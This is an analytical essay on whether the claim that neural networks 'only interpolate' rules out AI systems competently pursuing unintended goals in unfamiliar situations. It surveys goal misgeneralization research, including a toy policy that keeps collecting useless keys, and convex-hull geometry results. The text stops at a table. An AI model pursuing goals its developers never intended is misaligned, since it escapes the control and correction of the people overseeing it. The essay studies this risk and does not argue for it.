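# What "interpolation" must mean for the objection against out-of-distribution goal pursuit to succeed

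## What does the interpolation objection claim?

The interpolation objection is a response to warnings that artificial intelligence (AI) systems might competently pursue aims their makers never intended, in circumstances their makers never tested. Some machine-learning practitioners respond that neural networks, the kind of model behind nearly all current AI, only interpolate their training data. They argue that a trained network therefore cannot pursue a goal in situations unlike its training. In school mathematics, to interpolate is to estimate a value between known values. For example, if the temperature was 10 degrees at noon and 14 at two o'clock, it was probably about 12 at one. The word has no agreed meaning for a network whose inputs are images or pages of text, and whether the objection works depends on which meaning one picks.

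### Training and generalization

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable settings, called parameters. It takes a list of numbers as input, such as the brightness of every pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list from the previous one, and this new list is the layer's representation of the input. Inputs that look different can have similar representations. Two photographs of the same dog, for example, may differ in almost every pixel and still produce similar lists in the later layers.

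Training sets the network's parameters. Engineers supply examples with the desired outputs, a loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the parameters in small steps that reduce the loss. Reinforcement learning uses a reward function instead of desired outputs. The network chooses actions, the reward function scores the results, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers call a network that chooses actions a policy.

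A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence by itself that a model will do well on new data. François Chollet, a computer scientist who co-founded the ARC Prize for progress towards general AI, separates optimization from generalization in *Fundamentals of ML*, a chapter of *Deep Learning with Python*. Optimization means getting the best possible performance on the training data, and generalization is how well the trained model performs on data it has never seen. He shows that a model can improve at the first without the second, using MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. If the labels are shuffled, so that a picture of a 4 may be labelled 9, even a relatively small network will reduce its training loss. Its performance on other images never improves, because the shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn.

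According to Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, fitting the training data is only an intermediate goal toward accurate predictions for new examples from the same population. Theorists describe that population as a probability distribution, called the training distribution. An input is out of distribution if it comes from a different one, as when a car that learned to drive on dry roads has to drive on snow. New inputs can also come from the training distribution. A network that reads postcodes processes new handwriting every day, and nearly all of it comes from the same population as its training examples. Discussions of interpolation often fail to distinguish new inputs from out-of-distribution ones, but the warnings about goal pursuit concern inputs that are out of distribution.

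### The claim under attack

The objection has to refute a claim in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, where Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could learn goals that conflict with human interests and that "generalize beyond their fine-tuning distributions". By AGI they mean AI that performs at or above human level on a wide range of intellectual tasks. They assume that developers will build it much as they build current chatbots, by pretraining a network to predict a vast quantity of text or other data and then fine-tuning it through reinforcement learning based on human judgements of its behaviour. They present their claim as a conjecture about future systems, supported by early evidence from existing ones.

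A policy that behaves well in training can fail in two ways when the situation changes. It may become incompetent, which Ngo and colleagues call capability misgeneralization, or it may competently pursue an unintended goal, which they call goal misgeneralization. In their toy example, a policy was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. There were more boxes than keys in training, but more keys than boxes in testing. The policy still skilfully collected keys in testing, although most of them no longer opened anything. If it had run into walls instead, that would have suggested capability misgeneralization rather than a wrong goal.

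Ngo and colleagues give a reason to expect a policy's goals to carry over to unfamiliar situations. They argue that a policy copes with such situations because it has learned robust high-level representations, and that its goals will probably take shape in terms of those same representations. They cite InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned to follow instructions in English and that also followed them in French.

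Ngo and colleagues expect models to pursue goals outside the fine-tuning distribution, but not necessarily outside the pretraining distribution. The French example illustrates this limit, since InstructGPT's pretraining data presumably included plenty of French. To refute them, a critic must therefore show that a network cannot pursue a goal in situations unlike those in which it acquired the goal. Showing that the model was interpolating its pretraining text is not enough.

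"Goal" also needs a careful definition. For Ngo and colleagues, a policy has an internally represented goal when it regularly chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to a certain kind of outcome, which is the goal. They illustrate this with PlaNet, an agent with three learned parts: one estimates the current state of the environment, another predicts how an action will change that state, and a third predicts the reward. At every step, PlaNet generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and scores the results. If the part that predicts reward has learned to identify some outcome in the world reliably, that outcome counts as a goal.

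None of this requires consciousness or an explicit utility function, which is a formula that gives every outcome a score. In an endnote, Ngo and colleagues consider a stricter definition based on such a function but don't adopt it, because it is hard to specify what would qualify. They also allow that a single network without separate parts might predict and plan implicitly, and say it is an open question how much existing networks do this.

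A looser, behavioural sense of goal pursuit is enough to test the objection. A system pursues a goal if it competently steers towards some outcome, meaning that its actions tend to bring the outcome about from varied starting points and despite varied obstacles, and change when circumstances require it. A thermostat only just qualifies, because it steers towards one outcome and corrects for one kind of disturbance. The system doesn't have to predict anything to meet this definition, so the objection has more to rule out and is harder to defend. But the warnings don't depend on a stricter definition, because an unintended outcome that a system competently brings about does the same harm whether or not the system predicted it. Out-of-distribution goal pursuit is this kind of steering in situations that differ from those in training.

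### The argument in two premises

Written out, the objection has two premises:

1. Neural networks only interpolate their training data.
2. Pursuing a goal in a situation unlike training is not interpolation.

It follows that no neural network can pursue a goal in a situation unlike its training, but only if "interpolation" means the same thing in both premises. A shift in meaning is a real risk because a definition that makes one premise plausible can make the other doubtful. On a narrow definition, it is easy to agree that pursuing a goal in a strange situation isn't interpolation, but hard to believe that networks only interpolate. If the definition is broad enough to cover everything networks do, it may cover goal pursuit too.

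The objection therefore succeeds only if two claims are true on the same meaning of "interpolation". The first is that trained networks do nothing but interpolate. The second is that a system that only interpolates cannot competently steer towards an outcome in situations that differ from those in training.

It would be unfair to take practitioners' "only" and "cannot" completely literally. If networks sometimes go beyond interpolation but do so badly, competent out-of-distribution goal pursuit would be unlikely rather than impossible, and that alone would weaken the warnings considerably. The objection should therefore count as successful if "interpolation" has a meaning on which networks almost always interpolate and interpolation almost always rules out goal pursuit.

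The objection is strongest when it includes an account of how networks fail. On this account, training data determine the learned function only where there are data. Its values elsewhere are by-products of the fitting procedure and were not selected for anything. Steering towards an outcome takes a long series of well-chosen actions, which such by-products are very unlikely to supply. Networks in unfamiliar situations would still fail, sometimes disastrously, but their failures would be cases of capability misgeneralization. If this account is right, the loss of competence is itself a kind of safety barrier, because a confused system can crash a car but cannot carry out a plan against people who are trying to stop it.

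### Who says that networks interpolate

The two-premise argument about goals is a reconstruction. The best-known writers who describe networks as interpolators assert something like premise 1, and they nearly always write about competence, meaning what networks can and cannot do well.

Chollet states the objection most plainly. In the third edition of his textbook, *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), he still advises readers never to expect more of a deep learning model than "crude interpolation between its training samples". He uses "interpolation" in a technical sense, to mean movement along a network's learned approximation of the data manifold (a low-dimensional surface on or near which real data lie), and he holds that this succeeds only on inputs close to the training examples. Chollet made a similar point in a February 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces in *10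 posts tagged "francois-chollet"*. He wrote that large language models (LLMs), the networks behind chatbots, "work via memorization and interpolation", and concluded that an LLM is useful for automating a known task that matches its training distribution, but not for a job that requires adapting to novelty.

He came closest to reassurance in Willison's collection when he said in November 2023 that the technology needs regulation no more than databases or transistors do. He did not base this on interpolation, and he conceded in the same remark that reckless deployment of harmful applications might need regulating.

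Chollet's reaction to o3, a model that OpenAI announced in December 2024, raises the question of whether premise 1 covers whole AI systems or only the networks inside them. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles meant to test adaptation to novelty. Scores on it rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation, and Chollet wrote that it showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". As Willison records, Chollet suspected that o3 searched through many possible chains of reasoning while working on a puzzle, using the network to guide the search. If so, the network may still interpolate, but the system built around it does more. An objector can save premise 1 by restricting it to a single pass through the network, but then the conclusion also applies only to single passes, while the warnings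 are about whole systems.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, usually speaks of generalizing within or beyond a distribution rather than of interpolating. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, he traces his argument back to 1998, when he said that networks can generalize within the distribution of their training data but that their generalizations tend to break down outside it. His new evidence in 2025 came from a paper by Apple researchers, who tested models on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and almost never solved the eight-disc one. Supplying the solution procedure did not help. Readers soon commented under the article that other models had solved the puzzle with eight and nine discs for them. These anecdotes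 do not refute the experiment, but they suggest that the point at which models fail can change quickly.

Marcus argues in *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything* that unusual cases often require generalizing beyond a space of training examples, and that this is an inherent problem for networks because of the "localism" of the way they learn. He does not claim that networks merely look answers up. In *Breaking news*, he grants that current models generalize to some degree within the space of their training examples. He predicts considerable trouble beyond that space, but does not claim that generalizing there is impossible.

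Marcus doesn't find this reassuring either. He told an audience in December 2025 that the problem with LLMs is that "you can't really align them", according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). Earlier that year, he had written that alignment and safety would be hard to reach without reliability. The same premise about competence can thus support worry as easily as reassurance. If a network stops behaving well in unfamiliar situations, it may also stop following its instructions, so the objector has to show that it loses every dangerous competence in those situations too.

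The most vivid illustration of the objection comes from a podcast interview with Jeremy Howard, the teacher behind the fast.ai courses, excerpted with light edits in the forum post *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* (2026). Asked in effect whether LLMs can extrapolate outside the training distribution, Howard says no. He compares them to a curve fitted to points on a graph, which veers off wildly past the last point. He then softens this, saying that such a model can go outside its distribution, but not well. He also stresses that the training distribution is enormous and that nobody yet knows the limits of what interpolation within it can achieve.

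Howard counts a striking range of things as interpolation. Anthropic had reported that Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions, in the language Rust. Howard calls this interpolation between the compilers and the Rust code in the training data. One commenter on *Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs* asked what would fall outside the distribution if every recombination of existing texts, however abstract, falls inside it. The commenter added that blaming a failure on the distribution afterwards explains nothing unless one can predict the failures in advance. This is a good complaint, because Premise 1 has content only if some possible performance by a network would count against it.

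The closest published version of the whole argument is *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025), though it holds that LLMs extrapolate, rather than interpolate, from patterns in their training data, with the prompt directing them to the relevant patterns. The paper rejects the idea that an LLM merely produces the most likely next word. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a model answers 12, following the two examples by adding one to the sum, although 11 must be by far the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text. Yet the paper considers such abilities predictable, controllable and well short of advanced human reasoning, and concludes that "fears of uncontrollable emergence of agency are allayed".

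Part of their evidence comes from a planning experiment in which GPT-4 found a working plan for 35.6% of simple block-stacking problems, compared with 78% for people without special expertise. When the experimenters replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones but kept the structure of the problems, GPT-4's success rate fell to 0%, or to 2% with one worked example. This is evidence that competence can depend on surface resemblance to training data, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and its score does not show what later systems can do.

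The weak step in the objection is the inference from limited reasoning to a lack of agency. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues set aside models trained specifically for a task such as chess, arguing that beating humans at one game does not show general reasoning. That is reasonable for their purpose, but a chess program still works towards checkmate from positions it has never encountered, against the best defence its opponent can find. Whether or not those positions are unlike its training, the example shows that a system can pursue a goal without the general reasoning that Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues deny to LLMs.

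They use "extrapolate" in the mathematical sense of estimating values outside the range of known data points, yet they reach the same reassuring conclusion that others reach from interpolation. The reassurance must come from something the two views share, presumably the idea that a network's behaviour stays tied to its training data. Neither term specifies how closely the behaviour is tied to the data, or whether the network's goals are constrained too.

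Surveys show that doubts about generalization are common among researchers, but not that researchers hold the full objection. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, sorted 74 written answers to a question about misunderstandings behind people's concerns over AI risk. She took several kinds of answer to rest on the view that AI looks impressive in the few examples people see but often cannot manage even very slight variations on them. Those answers were about how far off human-level AI was. In a later survey of 475 researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* relates this March 2025 result to limitations listed in the association's report, including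 difficulty generalizing beyond training data. A researcher could accept all of this and still think that a less than general system might pursue an unintended goal.

### Five meanings of "interpolation"

At least five meanings are in play:

- Hull interpolation is handling an input that lies inside the convex hull of the training inputs, the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one.
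- Zero-loss interpolation is fitting every training example exactly, whatever happens on other inputs.
- Representation-space interpolation is handling an input whose representation lies among the representations of training inputs.
- Interpolation can also mean handling only inputs that are close to training examples, by some measure of distance.
- Or it can mean blending, so that the network's behaviour in a new situation is a mixture of behaviours it learned in training.

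Chollet defines interpolation in terms of learned representations, but the conclusion he draws from that definition is about closeness. Howard describes the C compiler as a kind of average between Rust programs and compilers, which treats interpolation as blending.

In statistical learning theory, the standard meaning of "interpolation" is zero-loss interpolation, which is fitting every training example exactly. This meaning is the easiest to rule out. Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 10 and the desired output always equals the input. Both f(x) = x and g(x) = x + sin(πx) fit every example exactly, because sin(πx) is zero at every whole number. But at x = 0.5, halfway between two training inputs, f gives 0.5 and g gives 1.5. Multiplying the sine term by 1,000 increases the difference from 1 to 1,000 and leaves the training loss at zero.

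Cosma Shalizi works out the same problem for noisy data in his notebook *Interpolation in Statistical Learning, or, Memorizing the Training Data* (2024). Each observation is a true value μ(x) plus random noise ε, with mean zero and variance σ². A function that fits the data exactly also fits the noise, so at a training input it predicts μ(x) + ε. A fresh observation at the same input is μ(x) + ε′, where ε′ is independent noise with the same distribution. The prediction is off by ε′ − ε, so its expected squared error is 2σ², compared with σ² for predicting the true value μ(x). Every exact fit has this same expected error at the training inputs, so it can't be used to tell good fits from bad ones, even though some predict clearly better than others at other inputs.

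Networks with enough parameters can fit their training examples exactly, even when the labels are shuffled. Language models generally don't, because the same words continue differently in different documents, and a model can't assign probability 1 to every continuation. So if interpolation means an exact fit to the training examples, Premise 1 is true of some networks and false of others. Premise 2 fails because an exact fit restricts a network's outputs only on those examples, and so can't exclude goal pursuit in new situations.

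The key-collecting policy shows how this applies to goals. While keys are scarce, a policy that gathers only as many as the boxes require and one that gathers every key it can find may take exactly the same actions and earn the same reward. They behave differently once keys are plentiful, and both may be highly competent by then. Which one training produces depends on factors other than how well it fits the training data, such as the network's design and the learning algorithm's tendency to favour simple solutions.

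## Do new inputs fall inside the convex hull of the training data?

Hull interpolation is the most literal way to apply the school meaning of "interpolate" to networks. On a line, one o'clock lies between noon and two o'clock. An image or a page of text is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and for such lists "between" usually means inside the convex hull of the training inputs, which is the set of their weighted averages. This meaning is also easy to test, because a computer can check whether an input is inside the hull.

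### The hull and how to test membership

If each input has only two numbers, one can picture the training inputs as pins in a board with a rubber band stretched around them. The hull is the band and everything inside it. Ruis's blog post *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, which explains the research paper of the same title, gives an example with four training inputs at the corners of a square: (1, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The point (1.5, 1.5) is inside the hull because it is the average of the four corners. The point (2.5, 2) is outside because no corner, and therefore no weighted average of the corners, has a first coordinate above 2.

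A point is outside the hull exactly when a straight line can separate it from all the pins. The vertical line at 2.25 separates (2.5, 2) from them, but no line separates (1.5, 1.5). The line becomes a plane when each input has three numbers, and a hyperplane, a flat surface that divides the space in two, when each has more.

The test works because each such surface corresponds to a cut-off on a score, which is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. If a new input is a weighted average of training inputs, its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't be higher than the highest of them. A new input is therefore outside the hull if it scores higher than every training input on even one such weighted sum. Conversely, for every input outside the hull, there is some weighted sum on which it scores higher than every training input.

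Being inside the hull is thus a demanding condition, because the input must fall within the training data's range on every possible score, including scores that combine many of its numbers. A man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 55 kg is within the ordinary range for both height and weight, but he may well be outside the hull of a sample of other men, because he is extreme on the score "height minus weight".

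### Why high dimension empties the hull

Ruis illustrates how the chance of a new point landing in the hull shrinks as inputs gain dimensions. Suppose a new point is equally likely to fall anywhere in a square with sides of length 3, and the hull is a smaller square inside it with sides of length 1. The point then has a 1 in 9 chance of landing in the hull. For cubes the chance is 1 in 27, and in d dimensions it is 1 in 3^d. In 100 dimensions that is about 1 in 5 × 10^47. Even this overstates the chance, because the hull fills the smaller cube only if the training set has an example at every corner, and a 100-dimensional cube has about 10^30 corners.

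A new input can have every number within the range found in training and still be outside the convex hull. With 10,000 training inputs, each made of 100 independent random numbers, a new input from the same source has about a 98% chance of having all 100 of its numbers within those ranges, but practically no chance of being in the hull. There are so many ways to weight and add 100 numbers that at least one of these sums is almost certainly higher for the new input than for any training input.

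Another cause is that nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional body is close to its surface. In a d-dimensional ball of radius 1, the fraction of the volume within distance r of the centre is r^d. For d = 100 and r = 0.95 this is about 0.6%, so more than 99% of uniformly random points are within 0.05 of the surface. The hull can't enclose a new point there unless training points land in the small region beyond it.

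### How much data would it take?

In *On the shape of the convex hull of random points*, Bárány and Füredi (1988) pick n points at random from a ball in d dimensions. They prove that, as d grows, the probability that none of the points lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if n is 2^(d/2) × d^(−ε), and to 0 if n is 2^(d/2) × d^(3/4 + ε), where ε is any fixed positive number. The threshold is therefore close to 2^(d/2), which in 100 dimensions is 2^50, or about 10^15 points.

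*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021), the paper that Ruis explains, brought the theorem into the debate about neural networks. It restates the theorem as a result about one new sample, whose probability of lying in the hull of N training points tends to 1 if N is greater than 2^(d/2)/d, and to 0 if N is smaller.

The claim about extrapolation follows from the 1988 theorem. If N + 1 points are almost certainly all corners of their hull, then the last of them is almost certainly outside the hull of the other N. So with fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, a new point from the same ball is almost certain to be outside their hull when d is large.

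Their claim about interpolation does not follow from Bárány and Füredi's theorem. Above the threshold, the theorem guarantees only that at least one of the points lies in the hull of the others, not that any particular new point does. The birthday problem has the same structure. Among 23 people, the chance that some two share a birthday is better than even, but the chance that a 24th person shares a birthday with one of them is only about 6%.

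A short calculation shows how large the gap is for the ball. The plane through a new point at distance r from the centre, perpendicular to the point's radius, cuts a cap off the ball. If no training point is in this cap, the plane separates the new point from the data, so the new point is outside the hull. The cap fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − r²), so it contains at most a fraction (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the original ball's volume. In 100 dimensions, about 63% of random points are farther out than r = 0.99, where this fraction is roughly 10^−85. It would therefore take something like 10^85 training points for even one to be likely to land in a typical new point's cap.

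*Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (Bonnet, Kabluchko and Turchi, 2019) proves the matching limit theorem. If the number of training points grows like (d/2x)^(d/2) for some fixed x, the expected share of the ball's volume inside the hull tends to e^(−x). That share is also the probability that a new random point is inside. Setting x = 1 gives (d/2)^(d/2) training points and a probability of about 37%. For d = 100 this is 50^50 points, again about 10^85. That figure is heuristic, because the theorem describes the limit as d grows, and using it at d = 100 assumes the limit is already a good approximation there.

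| Event, for random points in a 100-dimensional ball | Rough number of training points |
|---|---|
| At least one training point lies in the hull of the others | 10^15 |
| A new point has a 1% chance of lying in the hull | 10^52 |
| A new point has a 37% chance | 10^85 |
| A new point has a 90% chance | 10^134 |

Based on the restated theorem, we would expect interpolation with 10^15 training points, but the cap calculation puts a new point's chance of being in the hull at roughly 1 in 10^15. The slip therefore makes Balestriero and colleagues' case look weaker than it is.

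The exact number of points needed depends on the shape. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) contrasts the ball with the cube, where the threshold for filling most of the volume is about 2.14^d points, or 10^33 in 100 dimensions. But *A note on volume thresholds for random polytopes* (2020) proves that at least exponentially many points are needed for any log-concave distribution on a convex body, a broad class that includes the uniform distribution on every convex shape.

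### Curved data and real images

A defender of hull interpolation can object that photographs differ from random points in a ball because their pixels depend heavily on each other. Many researchers believe that natural images lie on or near a data manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. If a few dozen numbers are enough to locate an image on that surface, the large exponents for random points might not apply.

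Low intrinsic dimension doesn't guarantee that new points fall inside the hull, because a manifold can bend, while a hull consists of straight-line averages. A circle, for example, has intrinsic dimension 1, since a single angle locates any point on it. But a new point on the circle is always outside the hull of the training points, however many there are, because that hull is a polygon whose sides lie inside the circle. On a straight line, by contrast, a new point is in the hull as soon as it has a training point on each side, no matter how many dimensions the surrounding space has.

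Balestriero and colleagues ran 500,000 trials on synthetic data to estimate how often a new point landed in the hull. When the points followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution across all d dimensions, the number of training points needed to keep that chance constant grew exponentially with d. As Ruis reads the results, a 50% chance required about 10 training points in two dimensions and about 250 in seven. The number needed also grew exponentially when the points lay on a curve that wound through all d dimensions, even though the curve's intrinsic dimension was 1. When the points stayed within a flat four-dimensional slice of the space, adding dimensions around the slice did not change the number needed.

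The relevant dimension is therefore that of the smallest flat space that contains all the data. For a manifold that bends in many directions, this can be far larger than the intrinsic dimension. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, is a list of 3,072 numbers, and the hull of the 50,000 training images has the full 3,072 dimensions.

Balestriero and colleagues also tested real images from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They kept only a patch from the centre of each image, measured what share of the test images fell inside the hull of the training images, and repeated this with larger patches, up to 147 numbers per image. In a separate series, they shrank whole images by smoothing them and keeping fewer pixels, which preserves the layout but loses detail. In both series, the share of test images inside the hull fell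 exponentially as the number of dimensions rose, for all three collections. The share was already negligible well below full size, as even the largest patches held only 19% of the numbers in an MNIST image, 5% of those in a CIFAR image and less than 1% of those in an ImageNet image.

If an image's central patch is outside the convex hull of the training patches, the whole image must be outside the hull of the training images. This is because if the image were a weighted average of training images, its central patch would be the same weighted average of their central patches. A whole image can also be outside the hull when its central patch is inside.

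Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, tested complete images and found that every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 lies outside the convex hull of its training set, since a hyperplane separates it from the training images. He also measured the distance from each test image to the nearest point of the hull. For CIFAR-10, these distances ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter (the largest distance between any two of its corners), with an average of 10%.

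Those distances are moderate. The diameter of the CIFAR-10 hull is 13,621 in units of pixel brightness, so the average test image is about 1,400 units outside, while two training images are on average 4,838 units apart. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values or replaced the images with random points, the test points were much farther outside the hull, so real test images are related to the training images in a way that random points are not. But the distance is not just noise, because he also found that moving a test image onto the hull changes it visibly and that the change tends to affect the object in the picture.

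Yousefzadeh distinguishes two levels of extrapolation. A network can extrapolate moderately outside the hull but within the scope of its training set, as when a network trained on photographs of cars and cats labels a new photograph of a car. Or it can extrapolate beyond that scope, as when someone gives the same network a handwritten digit or an X-ray. He claims success only for the first level. For the second, he notes that a network trained on CIFAR-10 may confidently classify a handwritten digit as a cat.

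New inputs fall inside the hull more often in some tabular data than in images. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (Yousefzadeh and Mollick, 2021) reports that in a table of data from a 2018 challenge by the credit-scoring company FICO, only 54% of the test cases were outside the hull, and these were on average just 1.5% of its diameter away from it. Deep networks have shown no clear advantage over simpler models on this task. So new inputs do sometimes fall inside the hull, but mostly in data unlike the images and text that the argument about advanced AI is concerned with.

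### Every unseen text is outside the hull

For text, a short argument can replace the experiments, at least in the simplest numerical encoding, called one-hot encoding. It represents each word as a list with one position for every word in the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and a 0 everywhere else. A text is the lists of its words joined end to end. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a three-word text becomes 150,000 numbers, three of which are 1.

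Suppose the training texts are "the dog sat", "a cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the new text is "the cat sat". Each text scores one point for every position where it has the same word as the new text. The new text scores 3 and each training text scores 2. Any weighted average of the training texts also scores 2, so none can equal the new text, and the new text is outside the hull. The same argument works for any length L, because an unseen text matches itself in all L positions and any other text of that length matches it in at most L − 1. Padding shorter texts with a blank symbol extends the argument to texts of different lengths.

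Geometrically, every possible text is a corner of a polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat faces, and no corner of a polytope is an average of its other corners. Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid proved in *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube* that about 1.213^n random corners of an n-dimensional cube are enough for their hull to take up nearly all of the cube's volume. In 100 dimensions, that is about 240 million of the cube's 10^30 corners, and every other corner is still outside the hull.

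Two-dimensional pictures of high-dimensional data can hide this. Balestriero and colleagues used eight popular methods to draw the corners of such cubes in two dimensions. Each corner is outside the hull of all the others, but in the pictures many of them seem to lie among their neighbours. Someone who has mostly seen data in this form could easily conclude that new inputs fall between old ones.

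In one-hot encoding, then, a language model interpolates only when it receives a text it has already seen word for word. "The cat sat" counts as extrapolation even though each of its words has occurred in the same position in training. Jeremy Howard describes a C compiler written in Rust as interpolation, so he can't have the hull of one-hot texts in mind.

The argument may not hold after embedding, the first step inside a language model, which replaces each one-hot list with a shorter list of learned numbers. If the learned list for "Tuesday" were exactly halfway between those for "Monday" and "Wednesday", then "we met on Tuesday" would be the average of "we met on Monday" and "we met on Wednesday", and would lie in their hull. We would have to measure how often this kind of thing happens, as we would for the deeper layers of image networks.

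### What this does to the two premises

If interpolating means staying inside the convex hull of the training inputs, premise 1 is false. When networks classify images or continue texts, almost all the new inputs fall outside that hull. The premise is therefore false even if it requires only that networks almost always interpolate.

Ordinary success also undermines the account of failure that made the objection strong, on which a network's outputs away from its training data are mere by-products of fitting. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report an accuracy above 90% for a network on the CIFAR-10 test images, where guessing would achieve 10%, and every one of those images is outside the hull. Whatever determines the outputs there, it produces systematically good ones. Yousefzadeh attributes this to the combination of a network with more parameters than it needs to fit the data and a training procedure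 that happens to extend its decision boundaries well. (A decision boundary is the border between inputs that the network puts in different classes.)

Premise 2, by contrast, is true under this definition, at least when the inputs are images or text. Pursuing a goal in a situation unlike training is not hull interpolation, but neither is reading a new postcode. If being outside the hull prevented competent steering, we would expect it to prevent ordinary recognition too, and it doesn't. Being outside the hull is therefore no reason to expect failure. This doesn't show that networks can pursue goals out of distribution, because the test images in these experiments come from the same population as the training images, and recognizing a car is not steering towards an outcome.

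An objector might respond by drawing a larger boundary. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (Dubois, Dagan and colleagues, 2019) uses a rectangular hull, which contains every input whose numbers each fall within their range in the training data. By this standard, the tall and thin man is an interpolation, and so are nearly all ordinary test inputs, which makes premise 1 plausible again. But if every pixel has been fully dark in one training photograph and fully bright in another, the rectangular hull contains every possible image, including X-rays and random noise. Interpolation in this sense rules out almost nothing, so premise 2 fails.

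The rectangular hull is more informative when the feature is the length of a text. Dubois and colleagues trained networks to apply up to four operations in a row and tested them on chains of five to nine. They assumed that networks would break down on values outside the training range, much as the objection predicts. They therefore redesigned the attention mechanism, which selects the input words a network uses at each step, so that its internal values stayed within that range however long the input was. They report that networks with the new mechanism could handle longer sequences than those in training. A network's internal values can therefore stay within the training range even when the input is outside it.

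The objector's most natural reply is that the extrapolation is mild. Test images may be outside the hull, but not far outside, and it would be pedantic to refuse to call it "interpolation" when a network works a short distance past the edge of its data. Yousefzadeh's results support this. He calls the extrapolation moderate, and his two levels give the objector a natural place to draw the line, with networks competent inside the scope of their training and failing beyond it. Yousefzadeh and Mollick also cite an experiment in which Webb and colleagues gave networks visual analogies about objects of varying size, brightness and position, and found that performance tended to worsen with distance from the hull.

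This position is reasonable, but it replaces "inside the hull" with "not too far from the training data", which is interpolation as closeness. The geometry of the hull doesn't determine how far is too far. Yousefzadeh suggests, for example, some fraction of the diameter, but he warns that distances between images are not always meaningful, since changing the background behind a cat can move the picture a long way. He and Mollick define scope by the network's intended task, and they point out that this scope may exclude parts of the hull and include regions outside it.

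Being near the hull also doesn't mean being near a training example. The hull contains the average of a truck image and a frog image, which resembles neither. When Yousefzadeh and Mollick replaced each CIFAR-10 test image with the nearest point of the hull, a trained network's accuracy fell from above 90% to 33%. The replacements are vague blends that people would also struggle to name. But if nearness to the hull made networks competent, accuracy should have risen when the distance fell to zero. An objector who argues that the extrapolation is mild has to measure distance in some other way, and then show that networks lose competence as that distance grows.

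## Do networks interpolate in the representations they learn?

Photographs that differ in almost every pixel can have similar representations. An objector can therefore concede that new inputs, as raw data, are outside the convex hull of the training inputs, but maintain that their representations lie among those of the training inputs. This representation-space interpolation is much closer than hull interpolation to what Chollet means by "interpolation".

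### Chollet's definition

In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet and Matthew Watson start from the manifold hypothesis, the idea that all natural data lie on low-dimensional manifolds. An MNIST image has 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, so there are 256^784 possible images, but hardly any look like digits. The ones that do are connected to each other. A slightly altered 4 is still a 4, and a series of small changes can turn any digit into any other through images that all look like digits or nearly so. Interpolating, in this sense, means moving along such a path.

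Averaging the pixels of two digits is different from interpolating between them on the manifold of digits, and usually produces something like a double exposure. According to a caption in Manning's *Fundamentals of machine learning*, the publisher's summary of the chapter, every point on the manifold is a valid digit, but the average of two digits usually isn't. The finding that test images are outside the hull in pixel space therefore isn't evidence against Chollet's view.

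Chollet and Watson also explain how a network comes to interpolate in this way, describing it as a smooth, very high-dimensional curve that gradient descent bends gradually towards the training data. At some point in training, the curve roughly follows the data manifold, and the network can then handle a new input by relating it to training inputs nearby on the manifold. This works only if the training examples cover the manifold densely. If training continues for long enough, the network will instead memorize the data.

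The word "nearby" is essential here, because any point on a connected surface lies on some path between two training examples, however far it is from both. A route from Paris to Rome, for example, can pass through Antarctica. Allowing only the shortest paths would rule out such detours, but Chollet's restriction is about distance, which is why he calls what interpolation achieves local generalization.

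His definition places interpolation on the learned manifold and makes a second claim about how far competence extends. Researchers can test the first claim by checking whether new inputs lie among the training inputs once a network has encoded them.

### Hull tests on hidden layers

Balestriero and colleagues anticipated the claim that networks interpolate in the representations they learn. They tested it with ResNet18, an image-recognition network that turns each image into 512 numbers just before classifying it. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and, using only those, measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull of the training images. They did this with a network trained on ImageNet and with an untrained one, whose parameters were still random.

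| Images and network | Inside the hull on 10 numbers | On 20 numbers | On 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, trained | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet, untrained | 91% | 30% | 3% |
| CIFAR, trained | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR, untrained | 88% | 23% | 0% |
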